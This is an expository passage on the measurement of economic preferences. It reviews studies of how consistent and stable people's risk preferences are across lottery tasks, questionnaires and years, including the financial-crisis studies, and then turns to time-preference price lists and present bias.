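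The tasks also gave different results for the group as a whole. The estimated r was 0.84 on the certainty-equivalent list, 0.63 in the bomb task, 0.60 on the Holt-Laury list and 0.39 on the menu. A person with an r of 0.39 would value an even chance of 0 or 100 euros at about 32 euros, whereas one with an r of 0.84 would value it at less than 2 euros.

Holzmeister and Stefan checked, for each of the six pairs of tasks, whether a student's choices implied overlapping ranges of r. They left out 13 students who had chosen an option that was worse than another whatever happened. For the other 185, the ranges overlapped in 2.8 of the six pairs on average.

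Whether 2.8 is low depends on how often the ranges would overlap by luck, so Holzmeister and Stefan simulated three kinds of virtual participant.

- Participants who picked every answer blindly agreed in 1.3 pairs on average.
- Participants with a lasting r and a moderate random error in each task agreed with themselves clearly more often than the students did.
- For the last group, the computer drew each answer separately from the answers that students had actually given, as if it took the bomb answer from one student and the menu answer from another. These patchwork participants agreed about as often as the real students did. In 70% of repeated comparisons, a statistical test could not tell the two groups apart.

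By this measure, a student's four answers were about as consistent with each other as answers from four different students. The answers were still related, since the correlations between tasks were above zero, but counting overlaps discards information, especially when one range runs from 0 to 0.93. Even so, a person with one steady r and moderate noise would have given answers whose ranges overlapped more often.

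Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result. Students who scored well on a numeracy test, or who understood the tasks better, were no more consistent than the rest. The students also seemed to recognize how risky their choices were. After every task, they rated the riskiness of their choice from 1 to 7. On average, they gave the highest ratings in the menu, where the estimated r was lowest, and the lowest in the certainty-equivalent list, where it was highest. Each extra point, relative to the student's own average, went with an r about 0.13 lower.

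Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that the students deliberately took different amounts of risk, so we should hesitate to call them inconsistent. They argue that students who had fixed preferences and hadn't noticed taking different amounts of risk would have rated all four choices as equally risky.

The ratings are good evidence that the students weren't clicking carelessly, but weaker evidence that they wanted a different level of risk in each task. The woman with an r of 0.24 has a 43% chance of earning nothing in the bomb task, but can't get less than 3 euros from lottery 5. She could reasonably call her bomb choice riskier even though her r is the same in both tasks.

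### Thirty-nine measures in one day

Four money tasks can't show how tasks compare with questionnaires. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared both on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, and most of them spent eight hours in the laboratory. Each participant completed 39 measures:

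- 22 propensity measures, covering attitudes to risk in different parts of life as well as impulsivity and thrill seeking
- 9 behavioural measures from eight tasks, including the balloon, several kinds of lottery, a card game and a test of risky driving decisions
- 8 frequency measures, such as smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling.

Seven of the eight tasks involved real money. Participants started with a bonus of 10 euros in Berlin or 15 Swiss francs in Basel, and could at most double it or lose it all.

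After adjusting for age, sex and city, Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.08 between behavioural measures of risk preference, 0.20 between propensity measures, and 0.06 between the two kinds. We would expect higher correlations if all 39 measures in the study captured one attitude to risk.

If two participants are chosen at random, the one who took more risk in one task will not necessarily take more risk in another. With a correlation of 0.08 between the tasks and normally distributed scores, the same person would take more risk in both about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of 0.20, the figure is about 56.

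Frey and colleagues also ranked all 1,507 participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. The more the measures agreed, the further these averages would spread from the middle. For the behavioural measures, they spread only slightly more than they would have if the rankings had been random. The averages for the propensity measures spread much more widely, but still far less than they would have if the measures had agreed perfectly.

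### The general factor

Tests of vocabulary and mental rotation look very different, but people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Psychologists use a general factor of intelligence, called g, to describe what the tests have in common. Frey and colleagues looked for an equivalent for risk, which they call R. Their model divides the variation in each measure into a part due to R, a part shared with only a few similar measures, and a remainder.

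The study did find a general factor of risk preference, R. R and seven narrower factors explained 31% of the variation in the measures, while comparable models explain about 50% of the variation in intelligence tests. R accounted for 61% of the explained variation, or about 19% of the total. Six of the narrower factors covered health, money, recreation, impulsivity, traffic and work, and the seventh covered choices between lotteries.

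R explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural measures. When Frey and colleagues kept only the measures that were strongly related to others, 13 of the 39 remained, and none was behavioural. R is therefore common to what people report about themselves, including how much they smoke or gamble, but not to their choices in tasks. It captures almost none of risk preference as some economists define it, by lottery choices.

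R was also stable over time. When 109 of the Berlin participants repeated all the measures six months later, R had a test-retest correlation of 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for single propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures.

Some of this steadiness comes from combining many answers, which cancels out random errors. Frey and colleagues reply that combining doesn't always help much, since the factor for lottery choices gained little from it. However, that factor draws on far fewer measures.

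A lasting self-image could also keep R steady. Someone who thinks of himself as a daredevil may describe himself that way in every questionnaire, whatever he does in between. Against this explanation, Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity. People's ratings of their own impulsivity correlate at about 0.5 with ratings by others who know them, while laboratory tasks correlate with those ratings at only about 0.1. Self-ratings of impulsivity therefore seem to reflect something that other people also see. This evidence is indirect, because impulsivity is not the same as risk preference, but it makes it harder to dismiss self-ratings as mere self-flattery.

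The procedure could have favoured the questionnaires. Everyone completed the measures in the same order, with the questionnaires together at the end of the day, so a participant's mood or style of answering could have carried over from one questionnaire to the next. But most of the tasks also came one after another, in the morning, and their results still disagreed. Perhaps the sums of money were too small for people to take the tasks seriously. The questionnaire results agreed with each other without any payment, although it's easier to answer a question about yourself honestly than to think hard about a lottery.

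### Perhaps r is the wrong number

A defender of the tasks could object that raw scores, such as the number of balloon pumps, are too crude, and that a better theory might reveal a consistent attitude to risk. The obvious candidate is cumulative prospect theory, which has separate parameters for how quickly extra money loses its appeal, how much more losses hurt than gains please, and how far people overweight small chances. Someone with the same parameters in two tasks could then get different results because only one task involves losses or small chances.

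Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, tested whether people showed the same risk preference across six tasks from the Basel-Berlin study. People were inconsistent in how much risk they took, in their rank among the other participants, and in their prospect-theory parameters. Pedroni and colleagues attribute this at least partly to people using different decision strategies in different tasks, and suggest that people may construct their risk preferences while answering.

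This is a second analysis of the Basel-Berlin data, with the same 1,507 participants, and not a replication. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers and found that the estimates varied systematically with the method. *Context matters*, which compares several elicitation methods, reports that changing the method altered estimated risk aversion a great deal, while changing the theory of choice had less effect and changing the utility function had the least.

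### Half a million respondents

The Basel-Berlin participants were young, healthy and willing to spend a day in a laboratory. Bagaïni and colleagues sought a broader sample in panels, which are surveys that question the same people repeatedly. They found 101 panels that might be suitable, 33 of which had repeated at least one risk measure. They used those 33, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents, to study stability over time. They used 28 panels, with 356 measures and 460,333 respondents, to compare measures with each other.

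They calculated 65,432 correlations between pairs of measures, with an average of 0.17. The count is so high partly because they calculated correlations separately by sample, age group and gender, so they compared far fewer different pairs. The table shows their averages alongside those from Basel and Berlin.

| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.20 | 0.41 |
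| Two frequency measures | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two behavioural measures | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Propensity and frequency | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Propensity and behavioural | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Frequency and behavioural | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

Measures of the same kind agreed better in the panels than in the Basel-Berlin study, probably because the panels' measures were more alike. The panels' behavioural tasks were all about money or work, whereas the Basel-Berlin tasks also included a card game and a driving test. Measures of different kinds agreed equally poorly in both studies.

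Two measures also correlated more strongly if they concerned the same domain, such as health or gambling. Of the factors that Bagaïni and colleagues examined, sharing a domain explained the most variation in the correlations, followed by belonging to the same category. The reliability of the measures explained less than 1%, which suggests that noise is not the main reason the measures disagree.

*What are we measuring when we measure risk attitudes?* (Crosetto, 2022) reports results from *METARET*, a continuing meta-analysis of risk tasks, using pooled data on 17,321 participants. No two tasks correlated above 0.35, and agreement was worse when Crosetto converted the choices into a CRRA parameter. His data include those of Holzmeister and Stefan and of the Basel-Berlin team, so his results partly overlap with theirs. He likens the situation to that of 1962, when Paul Slovic found similarly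 low correlations and called for more care in defining and measuring risk taking.

### Why the tasks disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the tasks. The bomb task can distinguish a risk-neutral person from a risk-seeking one, but the menu can't, since both can choose lottery 6. Crosetto and Filippin (2016), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, measured the effect of such differences by simulating how people with known preferences would do several tasks. The tasks' estimates often didn't match those preferences, and this accounted for part of the gap between tasks.

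They then gave the tasks to real participants. The estimates differed between tasks by more than the simulations could explain. Practice, boredom and the wish to try something different cannot explain this, because each participant did only one task. The next table gives the estimates Crosetto reports from this work, converted into CRRA coefficients. It includes the investment game, in which people decide how much of their money to put into a gamble that returns 1.25 euros per euro on average.

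| Task | Estimated r, men | Estimated r, women |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Laury list | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Eckel-Grossman menu | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Bomb task | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Investment game | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Balloon task | −0.13 | −0.03 |

Women were much more risk averse than men on the menu, but in the bomb task and on the Holt-Laury list the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Whether a study finds a gender gap can therefore depend on which task it uses. The exact figures may be off, since Crosetto warns elsewhere in the same lecture that this type of statistical model can go wrong for very risk-averse people.

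Small changes in design can have similar effects. Holzmeister and Stefan describe a 2009 experiment by Bruner that used two price lists with the same expected payoffs. One list varied the prizes from row to row, and the other varied the probabilities. People's choices still differed markedly between the two. Crosetto and Filippin consider whether a sure option matters, because people may treat the sure amount as theirs and see anything less as a loss. This would fit the high r on Holzmeister and Stefan's certainty-equivalent list, where every row has a sure payment. But Holzmeister and Stefan's menu also has a sure option, and it gave the lowest r of the four tasks.

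People may not see risk the way the tasks define it. Crosetto describes an experiment in which about 7,000 people, including some 2,500 traders, rated how risky various investments looked. Their ratings depended most on the probability of a loss, not on how widely the returns varied. In Holzmeister and Stefan's tasks, nobody could lose their own money, so a participant who thinks of risk as losing money might see little risk in any of them. The same participant could rate her general willingness to take risks at 2 out of 10 if she was thinking of her savings.

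Self-ratings may also reflect attitudes that most lottery tasks leave out. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, tested 658 pupils at German schools for prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion. A prudent person would rather bear an unavoidable risk when she is well off than when she is poor. A temperate person avoids facing two separate risks at once. The pupils' self-ratings were related to prudence and temperance about as strongly as to risk aversion. If that holds for adults, a rating and a lottery task would disagree even if both were free of error, because the rating would also reflect prudence and temperance.

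If single answers are noisy, averaging several should bring out what the measures have in common. Menkhoff and Sakha (2014), in *Multiple-Item Risk Measures*, found that averaging seven methods reduced the noise. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2025), in *External Validity of Risk Elicitation*, had 161 members of the public repeat the same measures for two weeks. After a first session in the laboratory, participants did the tasks on odd days and the questionnaires on even days. The tasks were the bomb task, the Holt-Laury list, the investment game and a measure of dislike of losses.

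Averaging over the days made each measure far more repeatable, but agreement between the measures improved only slightly. It should have improved much more if noise had been hiding a common preference. The tasks also still agreed less well than the questionnaires did. *The convergent and external validity of risk preference elicitation*, a study of 4,282 Dutch people, used a statistical correction instead of repetition. This raised the correlations between methods, but clear differences between choices and self-reports remained.

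These results support a recommendation in *Context matters* to measure risk aversion in the kind of decision one wants to explain. Under this approach, an economist studying bidding would estimate r from bids instead of from a price list. That estimate is more useful for studying auctions, but the economist can no longer assume that r is a trait of the person and would be the same when she buys insurance.

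## Does a person's risk preference stay the same over the years?

Most people who describe themselves as risk takers still do so years later, though their answers match less closely as more time passes. Their choices between lotteries are much less consistent, and much of the inconsistency appears within minutes, before a preference has had time to change. Events such as the 2008 financial crisis can also make a whole group more cautious, but it is harder to show that the group's preference changed rather than its wealth or its beliefs about the stock market.

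### The same lotteries, minutes or days apart

The economist John Hey had 53 people visit a laboratory at the University of York five times. On each visit, they chose one lottery from each of the same 100 pairs. Morone (2004) reused Hey's data in *Comparison of Mean-Variance theory and Expected-Utility theory through a Laboratory Experiment*, which lists the pairs. One pair offered £75 for sure or a gamble with a 5/8 chance of winning £125, a 2/8 chance of winning £75 and a 1/8 chance of losing £25. The order of the pairs changed from visit to visit, and participants knew they could play a chosen lottery for real money.

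*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) reports that participants gave the same answer in consecutive sessions 89.8% of the time on average. According to *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences* (Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, 2016), the steadiest participant varied on only 3 of the 100 questions over the five sessions, and the least steady on 48. Even the least steady participant wasn't guessing, because coin flips would produce five matching answers on only about 6 questions, and this participant gave them on 52. Hey also examined whether practice makes people more consistent, and found in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (1999) that it did for some participants, while others' answers remained noisy.

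In an experiment by Spicer and colleagues, 155 people made the same 47 choices four times in one session, and any two answers to the same question matched 80.7% of the time. In a similar second experiment, 28 people made the same 72 choices twelve times, spread over three days in one week, and answers matched 76.0% of the time. Answers matched less often when more repetitions lay between them, but whether they came from the same day made no further difference. Repeating a block of questions in its original order produced no more matches than shuffling it, so the preceding questions probably weren't why people changed their answers.

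These figures give a rough idea of how often people slip. Imagine someone who always prefers the same lottery in a pair but picks the other by mistake with probability e. Two answers match if both are correct or both are mistakes, so the chance of a match is

(1 − e)² + e².

A match rate of 80.7% corresponds to a slip rate, e, of about 0.11, 76.0% to 0.14, and Hey's 89.8% to 0.05. A person with fixed preferences who slipped in about one choice in nine would therefore have about the same match rate as the average participant in Spicer and colleagues' first experiment. Slips are actually more common on some questions than others. In that experiment, people reversed themselves more often when the two gambles had similar expected values, so that choosing the "wrong" one reduced their expected winnings only slightly.

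Some reversals may reflect indifference rather than mistakes. A person who likes two lotteries equally can pick one now and the other next time without contradicting herself. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, showed 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times. About a quarter of them made choices that fit a single ranking of the lotteries across all 75 decisions, and about half of these people were indifferent between at least two lotteries. But Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that if every reversal counts as indifference, people will seem indifferent between almost everything.

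Practice also changed the choices. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 40% of participants made choices in the last round that fit expected utility theory with no indifference, nearly twice as many as in the first round, although nobody had told them how their lotteries turned out. We would expect this if people have a fixed preference and gradually learn to express it. Spicer and colleagues' participants also became more consistent, but as the first experiment went on, they chose the gamble with the higher expected value less often and the one with the smaller chance of the worst outcome more often. They may have been discovering that they disliked risk, or adopting a simple rule to get through 200 questions.

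A high match rate, meaning that most people give the same answer on two dates, is weak evidence that the people who take more risks than others continue to do so. If nine people in ten choose the safe option on each date, and their answers on the two dates are unrelated, 82% of them will still give the same answer twice. Researchers need correlations to measure whether differences between people last.

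### Retests over periods of up to twenty years

Bagaïni and colleagues calculated 74,264 test-retest correlations from their 33 panels, over intervals of up to 20 years. Only 1,674 of them concern behavioural measures. Lottery tasks need long instructions and sometimes real payments, so few panels repeat them.

To summarise the correlations, they used a model that Anusic and Schimmack had published in 2016 for personality traits. It predicts the correlation between two measurements taken t years apart:

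correlation = reliability × [1 + change × (stability of change^t − 1)].

The three parameters all lie between 0 and 1.

- Reliability has its usual meaning, and equals the correlation the model predicts when no time passes between the two measurements.
- Change is the share of the reliable variation that comes from factors that can shift over time. The remaining share lasts indefinitely.
- Stability of change is the extent to which those shifting factors carry over from one year to the next. At 0.9 they fade slowly, and at 0.1 they are almost gone after a year.

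The next table shows how the model works. The reliabilities are Bagaïni and colleagues' averages for self-ratings and behavioural measures. The other two values, 0.5 for change and 0.8 for stability of change, are invented and the same in both columns.

| Years between measurements | Reliability 0.61 (self-rating) | Reliability 0.25 (behavioural) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
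| 5 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

People's preferences change at the same speed in both columns. After ten years, each correlation has dropped to about 55% of its starting value. The behavioural correlations are lower because the measure is noisier, so a ten-year correlation of 0.14 doesn't show that people's preferences have changed greatly.

The real data broadly fit this pattern. Correlations fall substantially as the interval grows, and they fall further for self-ratings and frequency measures than for behavioural measures, whose correlations start lower. Bagaïni and colleagues found comparable patterns over time in all three categories, with some change but also long-term stability. The categories differed mainly in reliability.

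| Kind of measure | Average reliability | Least reliable domain | Most reliable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | Work, 0.52 | Recreation, 0.66 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | Ethical behaviour, 0.18 | Smoking, 0.91 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | Insurance, 0.21 | Investment, 0.33 |

Suppose two people answer the same measure twice in quick succession. If scores are normally distributed, a reliability of 0.61 means that the person who looked more willing to take risks the first time will look that way again about 71% of the time. With a reliability of 0.25, this falls to 58%, compared with 50% by chance.

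The behavioural measures did worse even though measures with more items are generally more reliable. Most of the behavioural measures combine several choices, whereas most of the self-ratings and frequency measures consist of a single question. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that people who rate themselves draw on many remembered episodes and so do some averaging in their heads. A lottery task records only a few minutes of behaviour, and the result may also depend on how good someone is with numbers.

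High reliability is not always evidence of a stable preference. People who smoke this year usually smoke next year too, but many of them are addicted, and some would like to stop. A lasting self-image would also make self-reports reliable.

Differences between survey panels accounted for 18.8% of the variation in retest correlations, more than the domain (13.5%), the interval between tests (6.8%), age (5.4%) or the kind of measure (4.2%). Bagaïni and colleagues couldn't identify which features of the panels were responsible, though the quality of data collection is one possibility. A retest correlation from a single survey is therefore an unreliable guide to the correlation another survey would find.

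The correlations for self-ratings were highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. Personality traits and reports of smoking, drinking and drug use follow the same pattern, but the behavioural measures showed no clear relationship with age. Men and women were about equally stable.

Overall, self-ratings and frequency measures of risk taking were slightly less stable than questionnaire measures of personality and self-esteem. Behavioural measures were considerably less reliable than questions about mood. Reliability in this model concerns measurements with no time between them, so changes in mood don't lower it. The result therefore means that lottery scores contain more random error than mood ratings do. Combining many self-reports improves reliability, as it did for the general factor R.

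### Eighteen smaller studies

Before these panels were pooled, evidence came mainly from studies that each retested a single group of people. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) lists 18 such studies for risk. The correlations between test and retest range from −0.38 to 0.68, but the extremes come from small groups, such as 23 American farmers. The table shows the studies with at least 100 participants and a known correlation.

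| Participants | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 109 American MBA students | 3 weeks | 0.55 |
| 489 Swedish twins | 1 year | 0.48 |
| 205 Dutch farmers | 1 year | 0.44 |
| 700 older Americans | 2 years | 0.27 |
| 666 Italian investors | 2 years | 0.13 |
| 124 American children and parents | 3 years | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| 12,000 older Americans | Several years | 0.18 |

Chuang and Schechter see no systematic difference between short and long intervals in their full list. In these seven studies, the correlations are mostly lower over longer intervals, as we would expect from the panel results, but seven studies with different questions are weak evidence for a trend. The twins' correlation is of a type that tends to be higher than the usual one, and the Italian study spans the financial crisis. According to Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos, some of the MBA students also had a reason to repeat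 their earlier answers, because the researchers had promised them $10 if they were among the most consistent tenth.

One small study used both kinds of measure on the same 43 German students and repeated them about a year later. The students' Holt-Laury lottery choices had a correlation of only 0.21 over that time, which was too low to distinguish from zero in such a small group. Their answers to risk questions from a large German household survey were much more stable. So the difference in stability between lotteries and self-ratings isn't only a result of testing them on different people.

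The published correlations may be too high, because researchers are less likely to write up a finding of no correlation and journals are less likely to accept one. Participants also drop out, and Chuang and Schechter suspect that those who can still be found years later have more settled lives and preferences. They expected this to make preferences look more stable in their own panel in rural Paraguay, yet the risk measures there were not stable at all. Random error, however, lowers the correlations.

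### Growing older

Retest correlations can't show whether people in general become more cautious with age. Schildberg-Hörisch's definition of stability allows average risk preference to shift in this way, but such a shift is hard to establish.

Suppose the 70-year-olds in a survey are more cautious than the 30-year-olds. They may have become more cautious with age, or their generation may always have been more cautious. Following the same people for forty years avoids comparing different generations, but any change might then be due to the recessions and changes of government they all lived through. Because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, no amount of data can fully separate the effects of age, generation and calendar year without a further assumption.

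Age may affect how much risk people take without changing their preferences. Retired people have no wages to make up for a bad investment, so they have reason to be careful with their savings even if their tastes are the same as at forty. Some people also drop out of panels or die, and those who remain may not have been typical when they were young. Using a lottery with stated odds doesn't solve these problems.

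### A lifetime of stock returns

Malmendier and Nagel partly avoided this difficulty in *Depression Babies* (2011). The title refers to Americans who grew up during the Great Depression and supposedly avoided shares for the rest of their lives. Instead of comparing generations directly, Malmendier and Nagel calculated the stock and bond returns that each household had lived through since its head was born. These histories vary within a generation as time passes, so the effect of past returns could be separated from the effects of age and calendar year.

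The data come from the US Survey of Consumer Finances between 1960 and 2007. People who had lived through higher stock returns reported more willingness to take financial risks, were more likely to own shares, and put more of their liquid assets into shares if they owned any. People who had lived through higher bond returns were more likely to own bonds. Recent returns had the most influence, but returns from decades earlier still had some.

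Malmendier and Nagel use the crash of 2008 to show how large the effect is. American shares lost about 36% that year after inflation, compared with an average gain of 8.2% a year since 1871. By their estimates, 2008 has a weight of 6.7% in the experienced return of someone aged 30 in 2009. The gap of about 44 percentage points lowers that person's experienced return by about 3 points, which should reduce the share of 30-year-olds who own stocks by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20%. The reduction should be about half as large for 60-year-olds, who have lived through more good years. For the younger person, the weight of 2008 falls to 3.8% at age 40 and 1.7% at 60. These are predictions from the earlier data, and they assume that nothing else changes.

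Malmendier and Nagel's design deals with wealth fairly well. They control for it, and they point out that high stock returns and high bond returns both make people richer. If wealth explained their results, living through good stock returns should also encourage people to buy bonds, but it doesn't.

The same result also counts against a general change in risk preference. Someone who had become more cautious about everything after a stock market crash should also be warier of other risky assets. The result is easier to explain if people learn about particular assets and, after a bad decade for shares, expect shares to do badly. According to the published abstract of *Depression Babies*, people who had lived through low stock returns were more pessimistic about future ones, which supports this reading. Malmendier and Nagel do not try to separate beliefs from preferences and say that either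 could account for their findings. The survey sample also included different households in each wave, so researchers can use it to compare people with different histories but not to track changes in any one person.

### Italian investors before and after 2008

*Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) compares the same people's answers to two questions about risk before and after the financial crisis. A large Italian bank surveyed 1,686 of its clients in the summer of 2007. In June 2009, interviewers reached 666 of them again by telephone and repeated the two questions.

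The first question was how much financial risk participants were willing to take for a higher return. The share who wanted no risk at all rose from 16% to 43%. The second question had fixed odds, so pessimism about the stock market alone would not change the answer. Participants imagined a room with two doors, one hiding 10,000 euros and the other nothing. They could open one of the two, or leave through a service door with a known sum.

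In 2007, the typical investor would have given up a gamble worth 5,000 euros on average for about 4,000 euros, but in 2009 would have accepted 2,500. The coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), r, rose from about 0.24 to 0.5.

This is better evidence of a shift in the average than of anything about individuals. The retest correlation of 0.13 suggests that the investors' ranking by risk preference also changed, but the questions were noisy. Answers to the two risk questions on the same day in 2007 had a correlation of only 0.12. Some people said they wanted no financial risk and then valued the gamble at nearly its full prize.

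Guiso and colleagues checked the main alternatives to a change in preference.

- **Sample.** The people who took part again had given similar answers in 2007 to those who didn't, and the bank's records showed similar investments in both groups before and after the crisis.
- **Wealth.** Investors with exceptionally large losses became more cautious about the gamble than others did, but risk aversion also rose substantially among people who had lost nothing.
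- **Expected income.** Retired people with state pensions and public employees with secure jobs became at least as cautious as everyone else.
- **Beliefs.** Investors' expectations about the stock market changed, and more of them refused to answer the question about it. The fixed odds in the second question should limit the influence of these beliefs, although people may still have thought more about the empty room.

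Guiso and colleagues conclude that neither wealth nor expected income explains the change, and they propose fear as a possible cause. To test whether fear could have such a large effect, they showed some students a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. These students demanded a risk premium 672 dollars (27%) higher than other students did, and the effect came entirely from those who disliked horror films. The film didn't change anyone's savings or job prospects, so fright alone can alter the measure. But the experiment can't show that Italian investors were still frightened in June 2009, or how long their caution lasted.

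The answers corresponded to behaviour. Investors whose risk aversion had risen were four times as likely as the others to have sold shares at the worst point of the crisis. But they had sold before the second interview, so some may have described themselves to fit what they had already done.

Weber and colleagues found contrary evidence from the same crisis when they repeatedly surveyed customers of an English online broker between September 2008 and June 2009. By March, the customers were putting less of a hypothetical 100,000 pounds into shares, but their answers to questions about risk attitudes had not changed. Their beliefs seem to have changed while their risk preferences stayed stable. Guiso and colleagues reply that the crisis had already begun by September 2008, so the English study may have missed the shift. This is plausible, but only a survey that started earlier could confirm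 it. Two other studies that Chuang and Schechter cite did find lower risk tolerance after the recession.

### Lost income, disasters and war

Ordinary misfortunes seem to have less effect. Chuang and Schechter cite several studies that found no change in risk preferences after changes in income, employment, health or family circumstances. In another, low-income Americans made similar risky choices before and after payday. These studies mostly compare the same people at two dates, so differences between samples can't explain the result. They could still have missed small effects, because a real change in r is hard to detect when the measure is so noisy.

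Studies in poorer countries have reached different results on whether hardship changes risk choices. In rural Paraguay, income loss, illness and theft had no detectable effect on them. In rural Thailand, Menkhoff and Sakha found that people became more risk averse after droughts, floods, higher farming costs or the collapse of a business. Such shocks also reduce wealth. After losing a harvest, a farmer may refuse a gamble she would have accepted the year before, because she can no longer afford to lose. Her refusal would be consistent with a fixed utility function.

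Studies of how natural disasters affect risk preferences have produced conflicting results. Of the 13 that Chuang and Schechter cite, five found that people became more risk averse after events such as earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, six found that they became less so, and two found no effect or no consistent one. Results for wars and political violence also conflict, with three studies finding more risk aversion and one finding less.

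Different disasters might have different effects, but the usual study design makes it hard to tell. Researchers usually arrive after the disaster and have no earlier measurements, so they compare people who were hit with people who weren't. If a flood destroys the houses nearest a river, the people who chose to live there may already have been less cautious than others. Afterwards the most cautious of them may move away, and those who remain may receive aid that makes them richer. Each of these would make the flooded group look less risk averse even if nobody's preference had changed. Survivors may also think floods are more likely than they did before, which could affect their choices about insurance but shouldn't affect their choices about bets on a coin flip.

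A pandemic's effect on risk preference is hard to measure because almost everyone is affected, which leaves few unaffected people for comparison. A survey that had measured the same people beforehand could show that their answers changed, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of fear of the disease from the effects of lost wages, government payments and months spent indoors.

Random assignment avoids the problem that people affected by an event may already differ from those who weren't. Chuang and Schechter describe an experiment in which researchers raised some participants' levels of the stress hormone cortisol, which made them more risk averse. As with the horror film, neither wealth nor the odds had changed, so this is good evidence that a temporary bodily state can alter risk taking. Longer-lasting changes are harder to assign at random. Nepali women randomly offered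 a savings account later took more risks than women who weren't, but the account may also have left them with more money to fall back on. Randomly assigned vocational training had no effect on the risk preferences of women in Indian slums.

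## How stable is measured patience?

People who would rather wait for a larger payment usually say so again when researchers ask weeks or months later. The test-retest correlations are mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, somewhat higher than for choices between lotteries. But a choice between money now and money later also depends on whether people are short of cash, whether they trust the researcher to pay, and how much use they have for the extra money. Their measured discount rate can therefore change even if their patience doesn't.

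### How two lists separate impatience from present bias

Researchers usually measure time preference with price lists in which the payments differ in date instead of odds. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, used lists in which the later payment was always $50 and the sooner payment started at $49 and shrank with each row. Someone who takes $35 today over $50 in a month gives up the 43% interest they would have earned by waiting.

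Suppose a person switches at $44, so that $44 today is worth the same to her as $50 in a month. Her monthly discount factor, δ, is 44/50 = 0.88. Her discount rate is 1/δ − 1, or about 14% a month.

Some people are especially impatient when they could have the money immediately, which economists call present bias. The usual model gives an immediate payment its full value and multiplies a payment t months away by

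βδ^t.

A β below 1 lowers the value of everything that isn't immediate. To estimate it, researchers repeat the list with both dates pushed back, for example to six and seven months from now. Neither payment is then immediate, so β applies to both and cancels out.

| | Worth the same as $50 in one month | Worth the same as $50 in seven months | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $35 today | $35 in six months | 0.70 | 1 |
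| Ben | $35 today | $44 in six months | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Ana and Ben look equally impatient on today's list. Ana is just as impatient about the distant dates, so she has no present bias. Ben's δ is 44/50 = 0.88, and since βδ must equal 35/50 = 0.70, his β is about 0.80. Meier and Sprenger added a third list, with payments today and in six months. The model predicts that Ben would value $50 in six months at about $18.50 today. A single β and δ rarely fit a person's answers on all three lists exactly, so Meier and Sprenger calculated the closest fit for each person.

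Present bias can lead people to reverse a choice even when their preferences are stable. Suppose Ben's β and δ stay constant, and he chooses $50 in seven months over $40 in six. Six months later he takes the $40, because he values $50 in a month at only $35.

### A tax office in Boston

Meier and Sprenger ran their study in 2007 and 2008 at a centre that gives people on low and moderate incomes free help with their tax returns. About 1,400 people took part, 250 of them in both years. Each person made 22 choices, and one person in ten received the payment from one of their choices.

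The group's results barely changed between 2007 and 2008. In 2007, the estimated β was 0.71 and the monthly δ was 0.954, equivalent to a discount rate of about 75% a year. Both estimates differed by less than 0.01 in 2008.

Individuals' choices were less stable. Meier and Sprenger compared the two years' choices of the 203 returning participants who had not switched back and forth within a list. In any one list, 43% of them switched at the same row in both years.

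| Measure | Correlation after one year |
|---|---|
| Single choices | 0.46 |
| Row of the switch | 0.43 |
| Present bias, β | 0.36 |
| Monthly discount factor, δ | 0.25 |

Summaries often reduce these results to one figure of about 0.4, as in the World Bank's *How stable are time preferences*. The measurements were one year apart, although Chuang and Schechter list the interval as two years.

The correlation for single choices overstates how well people kept their rank. It pools all 22 questions, and people are more likely to wait when the sooner payment is small, so answers would correlate even if everyone were equally patient. Meier and Sprenger simulated people with identical preferences and a modest rate of error, and still got a correlation of 0.45. The correlations for β and δ do compare people with each other, but each person's values come from only three switching points, so they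 are noisy.

The lists also gave only an upper or lower limit on the discount rates of participants who always chose the sooner payment or always chose the later one. About 23% never chose a later payment and 16% never chose a sooner one. Their discount rates could have changed a lot without changing any of their choices.

Participants had let Meier and Sprenger see their tax records, which showed that income rose by at least 30% for about a quarter of the returning participants and fell by at least 30% for about a sixth. Changes in income, unemployment, family size and tax refunds did not predict whose choices would change. All the personal and financial information together explained at most 8% of the variation in how people's answers shifted. That fits random error, though the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Only 26 people had moved into or out of unemployment, for instance,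 and only 24 had a change in their number of dependants.

### Retests from a week to two years apart

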